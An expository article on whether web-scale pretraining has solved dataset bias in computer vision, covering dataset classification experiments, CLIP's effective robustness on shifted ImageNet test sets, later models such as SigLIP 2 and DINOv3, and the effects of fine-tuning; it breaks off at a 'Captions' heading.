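# Has Web-Scale Pretraining Solved Dataset Bias in Computer Vision?

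## What dataset bias means and how it was first measured

Dataset bias in computer vision is a systematic difference between the images in a dataset and the visual world its makers want it to represent. Programs learn to recognize objects from example photographs. If nearly every car in the examples faces sideways, a program trained on them will do worse on cars seen from the front, even if it scores well on similar photographs. Since 2021 the field has turned to general-purpose models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images. These models lose far less accuracy than earlier ones when the kind of image changes, and some researchers take this as a sign that enough data can solve the problem. Yet a neural network can still identify which web dataset a single image came from far more often than chance.

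"Bias" is also commonly used to mean social bias, such as stereotypes in the data or a model that works less well for one gender or race. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) distinguishes this from dataset bias with the example of a collection of indoor furniture, which would have almost no social bias but would still be a very poor sample of the visual world. The two can overlap. A dataset with few photographs from poor countries misrepresents the world, and models trained on it may also work less well for the people who live there.

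Dataset bias also differs from random sampling error. Two random samples of photographs from the same collection differ by chance, but those differences do not recur in new samples. Liu and He showed this by drawing three "pseudo-datasets" at random from a single collection of Flickr photographs and training a network to tell them apart. When the sets were small, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training images, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images from the same three sets, its accuracy stayed at about 33%, the chance level. So a classifier that beats chance on images it has never seen has found a systematic difference between the datasets.

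### Name That Dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) used indirect checks to measure dataset bias. Measuring it directly would require comparing a dataset with the visual world, which would have to be represented by another dataset, possibly with biases of its own.

One of these was a game, Name That Dataset, now usually called dataset classification. They took twelve recognition datasets, including COIL-100 (household objects on a black background), the Corel collection of stock photographs, and the large web-gathered ImageNet. They drew 1,000 random training images from each and trained a linear classifier to identify which of the twelve an image came from. The classifier worked from simple hand-designed summaries of the images, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or a tally of edge directions. On 300 new images per dataset, the best version was right 39%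 of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

Obvious differences between the collections explain much of that. Some concentrated on city streets and others on countryside, some held professional photographs and others snapshots, and laboratory sets like COIL-100 looked unlike the rest. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars alone, cropped out of the images of five datasets. The classifier still picked the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Among the cars it classified most easily, those from Caltech-101 tended to be shown from the side, those from ImageNet tended to be racing cars, and those from LabelMe were often partly hidden behind small objects.

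A dataset can be recognizable without doing any harm, so the other main experiment tested for harm. For each of six datasets, Torralba and Efros trained one program to find cars and another to find people, then tested every program on all six. They did this once for whole images (does this picture contain a car?) and once for detection (where is the car?). Within each task, the training sets were all the same size, so differences in score could not come from some programs having seen more examples. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a program ranks the true cars above everything else.

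| Task | Tested on own dataset | Tested on the other five | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, whole image | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Car, detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Person, whole image | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| Person, detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

(The paper prints 48% for car detection, but its own averages give 38%.)

The results varied widely around these averages. A car classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on its own test set and 26.7 on the other datasets, while one trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark of the time, dropped only from 35.2 to 32.6. The averages also mix two effects, since another dataset's test set may be easier or harder as well as different. A person classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet itself, 33.9 against 20.7, because the people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were so easy to find. Using the same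 test set for every classifier gives a cleaner comparison. On ImageNet's car images, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, the one trained on PASCAL scored 43.9, and the other four scored between 14.6 and 33.1.

Torralba and Efros also measured how many training examples from one dataset it takes to match a single example from another. For detecting cars in PASCAL images, a LabelMe car was 0.26 times as useful as a PASCAL car. By their estimate, modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars would take about 50,000 LabelMe cars. Caltech-101 cars didn't help with this task. In most of the other pairings, data from a different dataset was still of some use. This matters for later work because, if bias mainly makes each example less useful, researchers can hope to compensate with enough data.

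Torralba and Efros suspected four causes of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from how the images are gathered. Keyword searches, for example, return only certain kinds of picture. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the middle of the frame. In a Google image search for "mug", Torralba and Efros found that almost every handle pointed right. Label bias arises because annotators use different words for the same thing. Negative set bias, the least familiar cause, comes from the images a dataset uses as examples of what is not, say, a car. When they tested car detectors against "not car" images pooled from all six datasets, the detectors trained on PASCAL, LabelMe and a scene collection called SUN09 lost between 16% and 20% of their score. They illustrated the problem with boats. Nearly every photographed boat sits on water, so a classifier can succeed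 by recognizing water unless the data also includes plenty of empty rivers and lakes. A link like this, which holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, is now called a spurious correlation.

Torralba and Efros took seriously the objection that the algorithms might be at fault instead, since people also learn to see in a narrow slice of the world and cope well enough outside it. They replied that no reasonable algorithm shown only the rear ends of race cars would conclude that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) repeated both tests, again on twelve datasets, with features from a neural network trained on ImageNet. The stronger features made the datasets easier to tell apart. They did not close the performance gap between test images from the training dataset and those from other datasets, and for some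 objects and datasets the gap widened.

### Pretraining, CLIP and the linear probe

By then researchers had found that a network trained to classify ImageNet's photographs was a good starting point for other tasks. Training a general model before adapting it to a specific task is called pretraining. ImageNet had begun as a benchmark, but pretraining turned it into a stand-in for the visual world. People had to label its images by hand, which limited its size. The web already has billions of images with accompanying text.

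CLIP, OpenAI's model for learning from such pairs, is the one that Radford, Kim and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs, with N = 32,768. A batch allows N × N combinations of an image with a caption, of which only N are pairs that really occurred. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists for the N true pairs point in similar directions and the lists for the N² − N false ones do not. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j (the cosine of the angle between their lists). For each image, training then pushes down the quantity

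−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images, and the loss is the average of the two. Training this way doesn't require a list of classes defined in advance.

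A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes that it has no labeled examples for. One writes out the class names as short captions ("A photo of a crane."), runs them through the text encoder, and gives each image the class whose caption lies closest. This is zero-shot classification. On ImageNet the best CLIP model got 76.2% right this way, which matched a well-known earlier network, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled training images that ResNet-50 had learned from. (The method has its own troubles: ImageNet contains both the bird and the construction machine, and the word "crane" alone does not tell the text encoder which one to look for.)

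"Zero-shot" means that a model was given no labeled examples for the task, but it may have seen the task's object classes, such as cranes, during pretraining. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query to keep the mix roughly balanced. The queries included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its classes.

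Other models do without captions as well. In self-supervised learning the training signal comes from the images alone. One method hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Another, which the DINOv2 model uses, takes differently cropped and recolored copies of one photograph and trains the network to produce the same features for all of them. (Features are the numbers by which a network represents an image.)

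Researchers use a linear probe to find out what such features contain. They freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on its features. If the classifier can separate cats from dogs, the features already contained that information in an accessible form. Retraining the whole network usually gives higher accuracy, but Radford and colleagues preferred the probe for much of their testing because retraining can hide what pretraining failed to learn by making up for it. A probe can be trained to predict any image label, including the name of the dataset the image came from.

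### Where the images come from

Much of the recent evidence about dataset bias comes from six datasets, which Liu and He chose because they are large, general, and used for pretraining.

| Dataset | Source of the images | Images or pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 99.2 million |
| CC | Web pages at large | 12.4 million |
| DataComp | Common Crawl | 1.4 billion |
| LAION | Common Crawl | 2.3 billion |
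| WIT | Wikipedia | 11.5 million |
| ImageNet | Search engines | 14 million |

YFCC is the least filtered of these datasets. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, took photographs that Flickr users had uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse. They removed only items that users had marked as "screenshot" or "other". They favored photographs with a geographic coordinate, which make up nearly half the collection, and drew the rest at random. The 25 most common cameras in YFCC are almost all digital single-lens reflex models, apart from a few iPhones, although iPhones dominated Flickr as a whole at the time. Thomee and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of photographer who chooses a Creative Commons license. In most other respects, the collection closely matched a random sample of public Flickr uploads, so it represents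 Flickr well, though not necessarily the world.

In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) built CC from web images and their alt-text, the description that a page can attach to a picture for readers who cannot see it. They kept only JPEG files larger than 400 pixels whose longer side was at most 2.5 times the shorter, and excluded pornography. The text had to contain 3 to 256 words, include a noun and a determiner (a word like "the"), and overlap with the labels that Google's image-recognition service gave the picture. The rules on format, size and shape concern the file, so they can leave a collection with a recognizable technical profile whatever its pictures show.

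DataComp and LAION both start from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and both use CLIP as a filter. According to *DataComp* (2023), by Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, LAION-2B keeps an image if its caption is in English and an OpenAI CLIP model scores the similarity of image and caption above 0.28. For DataComp, they tried to download about 40 billion images and obtained 16.8 billion, then removed unsafe material (around 19% of the total) and near-copies of images in the test sets they planned to use. They kept a random 12.8 billion of the remaining images and blurred the faces. Researchers usually use "DataComp" to mean a subset of 1.4 billion image-caption pairs. Each pair had to be among the 30% that CLIP scored highest, and its image had to belong to a group of similar pictures that was the nearest match for at least one ImageNet training image.

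Gadre and colleagues wanted the dataset that produced the best models. A CLIP model trained on the 1.4 billion pairs their filter selected reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for the same model trained on all 12.8 billion. But the filter achieved this partly by making the collection more like ImageNet, which is itself one of the six datasets. A smaller, more selective dataset can be better for training while being a less faithful sample of the web.

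Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues (2021) built the WIT dataset from Wikipedia. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), it pairs 11.5 million distinct images with 37.6 million sets of text in 108 languages, and benefits from the checking that Wikipedia's editors had already done. (It is unrelated to OpenAI's private training set for CLIP, which is also called WIT, for WebImageText.) ImageNet, the oldest of the six, came from keyword searches on several search engines in several countries, which Torralba and Efros recommended as a partial remedy for selection bias. Most tests use a subset with 1,000 classes and the 1.28 million training images mentioned above, which crowd workers labeled.

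### What "solved" could mean

Yuille and Kersten (2026) take the optimistic view in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, an overview of the field from February 2026. They argue that models fail on images from a new source because their datasets are too small to represent the complexity of natural images. To them, recent general-purpose models trained on enormous collections suggest that datasets have a critical size, beyond which, for some visual tasks, "the algorithms work on almost all real-world images". Their examples include DINOv2; Segment Anything, which outlines the objects in a picture; and Depth Anything, which estimates how far away things are.

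Yuille and Kersten limit their claim to "some visual tasks", and they do not say what the critical size is or how one would know that a dataset had passed it. They also conjecture that Bayesian methods, which build in explicit knowledge of how the world gives rise to images, will still be necessary for systems whose failures people can understand. Still, the core idea is reasonable and fits the 2011 measurements. If an example from another dataset is worth a quarter of one from the target dataset, a thousand times more data should more than make up the difference, provided the extra data contains the missing kinds of image. Applying the same selection rule to more of the web will not add kinds of image that the rule excludes entirely.

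Whether web-scale pretraining has solved dataset bias depends on which of three questions one is asking.

The separability question is whether images from different datasets can still be told apart. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) reason that two unbiased samples of the same world would be indistinguishable. To test this, researchers train a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from, then compare its accuracy on new images with chance. If it beats chance, at most one of the datasets can be a faithful sample, but the difference may not be important. The classifier may be responding to a content difference (the objects, scenes or style that the images show) or to a processing trace (a mark left by compression, resizing or the camera). An experiment has to separate these before researchers can infer much about the pictures from its accuracy. Accuracy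 at chance would not prove that the datasets are unbiased, since two collections that passed through the same filter could share the same gaps.

The transfer question is whether a model trained on one source of images loses accuracy on images from another. Torralba and Efros answered it for 2011 with their six-by-six comparison. For newer models, the evidence usually comes from test sets that show ImageNet classes under changed conditions, such as in sketches or from odd angles. A raw drop in accuracy can mislead because some test sets are harder than others, as the person classifiers showed. Researchers therefore also measure effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on the changed images than its standard score would predict. Yuille and Kersten are optimistic about both transfer and coverage. They could be right about both even if a network could still sort every web image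 by dataset, provided it did so using only compression artifacts.

The coverage question is whether the training data represents the world well enough that models do not inherit its gaps and skews. It is the question closest to the definition of dataset bias and the hardest to answer, because there is no unbiased sample of the world to compare with, an obstacle Torralba and Efros met at the start. Researchers therefore have to test one part of the world at a time. They pick a part that they suspect the data neglects, such as homes in poor countries or animals away from their usual backgrounds, gather images of it independently, and compare a model's accuracy there with its accuracy elsewhere. The most important result is the accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst, since a good average can hide it. These tests can expose a gap but cannot show that none remain, because someone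 has to think of a gap before testing for it.

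## How robustness is measured and how much CLIP gained

Most of the recent evidence on the transfer question comes from five test sets. Each uses ImageNet's class names with different pictures, so researchers can compare a model's score with its accuracy on ImageNet's own 50,000 test images (its standard accuracy).

| Test set | What it shows | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes |
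| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings, toys and origami | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50,889 images, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 images, 200 classes |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in varied scenes and positions | 113 classes shared with ImageNet |

All but ObjectNet appear, with these sizes, in *U-JEPA* (2026), a November 2026 paper on learning from images and text together.

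ImageNetV2 looks like the mildest change, since it was built by repeating the steps that produced the original test set. People score about the same on both, but models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 points. ImageNet-A is deliberately difficult. It contains labeled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. For ObjectNet, contributors photographed objects in their own homes, often from odd angles or against unusual backgrounds.

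On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a model normally chooses among 200 classes, which is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. A model can therefore score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet without being better at recognizing sculptures than photographs. A fair comparison uses ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes.

All five sets contain unaltered photographs, drawings or other images made by people. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the use of such images a natural distribution shift. A synthetic shift uses existing images that a computer has altered, for example by adding noise or blur. They tested 204 models and found that success on synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted success on natural ones.

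### Why raw accuracy misleads

In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B has the better shifted score, but it loses 14 points while model A loses 5. Ranking the two by shifted accuracy would put model B first for being good at ImageNet, which the standard test already measures.

Among the 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness, standard accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, to two decimals) and ObjectNet accuracy nearly as well (r² = 0.95). So a new network that beats its predecessors on ImageNetV2 may just be a better ImageNet classifier, with as large a gap between its standard and ImageNetV2 accuracy as the earlier models would lead one to expect.

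Effective robustness takes out the part of the score that standard accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Here f is the model, and β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted test set expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with standard accuracy x. To find β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a straight line through the ordinary models for each shifted test set. On this scale, a gain from 90% to 95% is larger than a gain from 50% to 55%, which suits accuracies because they cannot exceed 100%. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

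On ImageNetV2, in round numbers, an ordinary model with 75% ImageNet accuracy loses about 12 points, so the baseline is 63%. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy loses about 6 points and scores 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. A model that scored 85% on ImageNet and 75% on ImageNetV2 would beat the CLIP model by 6 points on ImageNetV2. But an ordinary model with 85% ImageNet accuracy should get about 76% on ImageNetV2, if the drop between the two test sets is the same in log-odds as before, so the more accurate model's effective robustness would be about −1 point.

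A model with high effective robustness (ρ) is not necessarily useful, because a technique can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces in a given model. For example, networks trained to withstand deliberately altered pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between neighboring video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than without the technique.

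Before CLIP, hardly anything raised models above the line on natural shifts. The main exceptions had trained on much more data, and even they gained little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, was 0.23 points below it.

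### CLIP and a ResNet-101 of equal accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test, so the difference in their accuracy on each shifted test set approximates CLIP's effective robustness without a fitted line.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
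| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

These differences are very large by the standards of 2020, when 2 points was a good result. CLIP closes about half of the ResNet's gap on ImageNetV2, and it gains more on images that differ more from ImageNet's photographs, such as sketches and pictures of sculptures.

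The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, overstates CLIP's advantage. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A ResNet-101 is a deeper network of the same design with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so its 2.7% score largely reflects how the dataset's makers chose the images. Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet-A scores stay near chance for models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on standard ImageNet and improve steeply for models above it, a bend they call a "knee." The ResNet-101 is right at this bend. Leaving ImageNet-A out lowers CLIP's average advantage from 41 points to 33, which is still very large.

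Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP models on seven natural shifts (these five and two sets of video frames). They report that the models shrink the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, the figure for their best model.

Smaller CLIP models show the same pattern. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compares ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model that scores 63.4% on ImageNet, with a ResNet-101 that scores 77.2%. The CLIP model is ahead on four of the five shifted sets: 42.3 to 27.6 on sketches, 69.2 to 39.8 on renditions, 44.1 to 36.6 on ObjectNet and 31.4 to 4.5 on ImageNet-A. The ResNet is still the better choice for labeling photographs much like ImageNet's. It leads 65.6 to 56.0 on ImageNetV2, although the CLIP model loses fewer points from its own standard score.

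### Scores since 2021

Later models have much higher raw scores. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Google DeepMind models trained on a collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. The models follow CLIP's general plan, but they are trained to judge whether each image-caption combination is a true pair, instead of picking the right caption out of the batch. The zero-shot scores below come from the paper's comparison, which also covers SigLIP, the previous version, and DFN, a CLIP-style model trained on data filtered by a neural network.

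| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DFN, ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| SigLIP, So/14 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 80.5 |
| SigLIP 2, So/14 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| SigLIP 2, g/16 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 |

(The CLIP model here takes smaller images than the one Radford and colleagues compared with the ResNet-101, hence its slightly lower scores. The codes after the names give the size of the network and of the patches into which it cuts an image.)

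The largest SigLIP 2 model scores almost 11 points more than CLIP on ImageNetV2, but it also scores 9.5 points more on ImageNet. Using the baseline of about 76% worked out above for a model with 85% ImageNet accuracy, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is roughly 4 points, no better than CLIP's. This estimate is extrapolated from rounded figures and could be off by a point or two. Still, most of the progress on ImageNetV2 since 2021 looks like what one would expect from better ImageNet accuracy.

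ObjectNet is harder to dismiss in this way, since CLIP-style models have gained 18 points on it. But one comparison at equal ImageNet accuracy shows a smaller gain. SigLIP with larger input images reaches 83.2% on ImageNet, the same as the So/14 version of SigLIP 2 in the table. On ObjectNet it scores 82.9%, which is 1.7 points below SigLIP 2.

Models trained on images alone, without captions, have also caught up on these shifts. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced the successor to DINOv2 and tested it by training a linear probe on ImageNet, then applying that classifier to the shifted sets. The new model beat DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it scored higher than the image-text model SigLIP 2 and slightly below the one from *Perception Encoder* (2025). On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, its results were comparable to theirs.

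Scale also helps within one family of models. In *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, Cherti (2023) plotted the errors of OpenAI's CLIP models and of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, against the computing power used in training. Average error on the five shifted sets fell steadily as computing power grew, and it fell faster than error on ImageNet. The fitted exponents were 0.13 for the shifted sets and 0.11 for ImageNet in one family, and 0.24 and 0.16 in the other. With the first pair of exponents, ten times the computing power would cut shifted error by about 26% and ImageNet error by about 22%. These errors are not adjusted for standard accuracy, so better standard accuracy would again predict part of the improvement.

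### How much depends on the baseline

Effective robustness is measured relative to particular models, so choosing different models can change the result. In the SigLIP 2 comparison, DFN and SigLIP have identical ImageNet scores and nearly identical ImageNetV2 scores, yet SigLIP is 5.7 points ahead on ObjectNet. Whether SigLIP looks unusually robust or DFN looks unusually fragile depends on which one is the baseline. Tschannen and colleagues note that DFN's filtering network had been trained on ImageNet, which may have raised DFN's ImageNet score more than its ability to recognize objects in general. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this is only a possible explanation.

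A deeper difficulty is that the ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet, while for zero-shot CLIP, ImageNet is one outside test among several. The ResNet's drop therefore measures how much accuracy it loses when images stop resembling its training data, whereas CLIP's drop is the difference between two test sets that may be about equally unlike its training data. Testing CLIP on held-out images from its own training source, and measuring its drop from that score, would make the comparison more equal. If CLIP scored much higher on those images than on ImageNet, it would look less robust than the table above suggests. The usual measure is still useful for predicting which model will hold up on sketches or odd angles, but it is less informative about whether CLIP copes better with images unlike its own training data.

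Zero-shot models also have an advantage because they can use each test set's own class names. One of the video test sets has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model is scored as correct if it predicts "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person". When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP these names for each dataset, its average effective robustness rose by 5 points. Almost all of this came from the video sets, one of which gained 26.9 points. The change therefore matters for the seven-set average but very little for the five sets in the table, where ObjectNet gained 2.3 points and the others gained nothing.

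The captions can also name the kind of shift being tested. The standard list of ImageNet captions in *Perception Encoder* includes "a sketch of a", "a tattoo of a" and "the origami", each followed by the class name. The list allows for sketches even though the model was given no labeled ones. Such wording probably accounts for little of the gain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to its diverse training data and finds that using language at test time adds little or nothing.

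### What fine-tuning does to the gain

People who use a pretrained model for a specific task often train it further on labeled examples. Doing this to CLIP raises its accuracy on images like those examples but can lower it on other kinds of images.

Radford and colleagues tried the mildest form of adaptation, a linear probe trained with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate to about three years of progress in the field. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 5.8 points, but it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on renditions. The extra accuracy evidently came from features of ImageNet that ImageNetV2, a close copy, shares and the other four sets do not.

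The loss of robustness grows with the number of labeled examples. With 16 per class, the classifier matches zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but is already less robust, and with all of ImageNet's labels, most of the effective robustness is gone. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a web page published with the paper, compares models trained for a benchmark to a student who studies only past exam questions. The comparison fits this experiment well, though Radford and colleagues say they do not know whether the gain in ImageNet accuracy came from spurious correlations.

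Fine-tuning the whole network gives less discouraging results. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports these figures for ViT-B/16 networks trained in three ways. The right-hand column is the average over the five shifted sets.

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot | 68% | 60% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81% | 55% |
| Trained on ImageNet with labels, no CLIP | 80% | 41% |

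Fine-tuning costs CLIP 5 points on the shifted sets, but it remains 14 points ahead of the network that never had CLIP's pretraining, at almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Radford and colleagues had concluded that an adapted CLIP was about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet models. The two results are compatible, because the best earlier models included some that had trained on extra data and already lay above the baseline. Against an ordinary ImageNet model, a good part of CLIP's advantage survives. (ImageNet-A pulls down the 41% for the reason given earlier, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller.)

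The size of the loss also depends on the pretraining data. Among the larger ViT-L/14 models, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 75% to 85% on ImageNet but lowered it from 72% to 67% on the shifted sets. A version pretrained on DataComp fell from 76% to 71% on the shifted sets, while two versions pretrained on LAION data stayed at 64% and 66%. A model whose shifted accuracy stays the same still loses effective robustness if its ImageNet accuracy rises, because the baseline rises too.

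One simple, partial remedy is to average the weights of the zero-shot model with those of its fine-tuned version, which can keep much of the robustness and much of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning. DINOv3's results also suggest that training a classifier on ImageNet doesn't have to ruin a model's performance on shifted images, at least when the features are good enough.

### Pose, noise and handwriting

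An average over test sets can hide particular weaknesses. To look for them, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, used ImageNet-X, a set of labels that record what is unusual about each image in ImageNet's standard test set, such as the object's pose, its color, or that part of it is out of view. They compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ten of these factors. Following the logic of effective robustness, they checked whether a model did better on the images affected by each factor than its overall accuracy would predict.

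CLIP models did better than the others on six factors: objects smaller or larger than usual, objects with an unusual color, texture or shape, and uncommon subcategories of a class. They followed the same trend as the ImageNet models on unusual backgrounds, and did worse on pose and partly visible objects. CLIP can be weak on pose and still have a 39.7-point lead on ObjectNet, which is full of objects in strange positions, because ObjectNet also changes the setting and the style of photograph. The unusual poses in ImageNet-X are also limited to those found by ordinary image searches, because its images come from ImageNet.

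CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet did better than zero-shot CLIP on partly visible objects and unusual patterns, but worse on texture and large objects. Tu and colleagues tried several fine-tuning methods and found none that helped consistently.

Random noise is another weak point for CLIP. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, added Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain from a camera sensor, to ImageNet's test images and tracked how the ranking of 1,174 pretrained models changed. Four CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet each dropped between 74 and 158 places, while four models of the same design with ordinary supervised pretraining all rose. Ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, since a model that starts near the bottom has more room to rise, but the accuracy figures show the same pattern. One CLIP model fell from 85.3% to 67.1%, while a supervised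 model that started at 85.1% fell only to 74.5%.

Kim and colleagues trace the weakness to preprocessing, which subtracts a fixed mean from each color channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The standard deviations are about 0.26 to 0.28 for CLIP and 0.5 for the supervised models. Dividing by a smaller number makes the noise larger, and they prove that this raises the bound on the network's worst-case response by a factor of up to 1.91. They also fine-tuned models on photographs of cats and dogs with each set of constants, then tested them on noisy images. Using the 0.5 constants raised accuracy from 70.2% to 77.3% for OpenAI's CLIP and from 54.0% to 75.6% for a version trained on LAION.

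So the constants matter, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause. With the same 0.5 constants, two supervised models scored 89.2% and 92.6% on the noisy photographs, well above either CLIP model. Giving those supervised models CLIP's constants lowered their scores by a point or less. The mathematical bound doesn't show that the constants are the whole cause either, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies the picture's contrast along with the noise. The weakness also doesn't seem to come with large-scale pretraining in general, since DINOv3 had the best score of the models in its comparison on ImageNet-C, a test set of images with noise, blur and other computer-made damage.

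Radford and colleagues found their own counterexample in MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP classifies 88% of them correctly, which is worse than a basic linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. CLIP handles digitally rendered text well, but a search of its training data found almost no images resembling MNIST's. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness of neural networks and relies on a training set so large and varied that most test images will resemble something in it. CLIP also does poorly on other specialized images. The small ViT-B/32 model scores 7.5% zero-shot on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and 13.0% on FMoW, a set of satellite images.

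## Whether diverse training data explains CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, any of which could have produced its robustness. It was trained on about 300 times as many images, and they came from a different source. It learned from captions instead of class labels, used a contrastive loss (which matches images with captions within a batch), and classified test images by comparing them with written prompts. If the captions or the loss made it robust, the gain has little to do with dataset bias, since the same method would have worked on the old data. If the images did, whether collecting more of the web will keep helping depends on which property of the images was responsible.

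Fang and colleagues tested these five candidates and concluded that four of them contribute little or nothing to effective robustness. That left the training distribution, meaning the mix of images in the training set, and they credited its greater diversity. An argument by elimination can go wrong if the list leaves out the true cause, or if two factors that do nothing alone matter in combination. (Radford and colleagues had already found that architecture and model size did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models.)

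### The size of the training set

To assess the role of dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which researchers trained models on random fractions of a dataset. Smaller fractions lowered accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies, so their effective robustness did not change. A random tenth of a collection keeps roughly the same proportions of sketches, studio photographs and so on, so this test separates the amount of data from the kind of data.

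Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuned models in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023). They pretrained networks on ImageNet or on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, then fine-tuned them on iWildCam and tested them on pictures from cameras that were not in the training data. The number of pretraining images affected effective robustness more than anything else they varied. Pretraining on 5,000 images made almost no difference, but pretraining on 25,000 helped noticeably, even though the fine-tuning set was about five times larger than that.

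These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. In the earlier experiments, researchers shrank a model's only dataset, while Ramanujan and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data fixed and varied how much the model had learned in pretraining. Their result shows that the rule about size has limits, but it does not make size a likely explanation for zero-shot CLIP's robustness.

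### Captions

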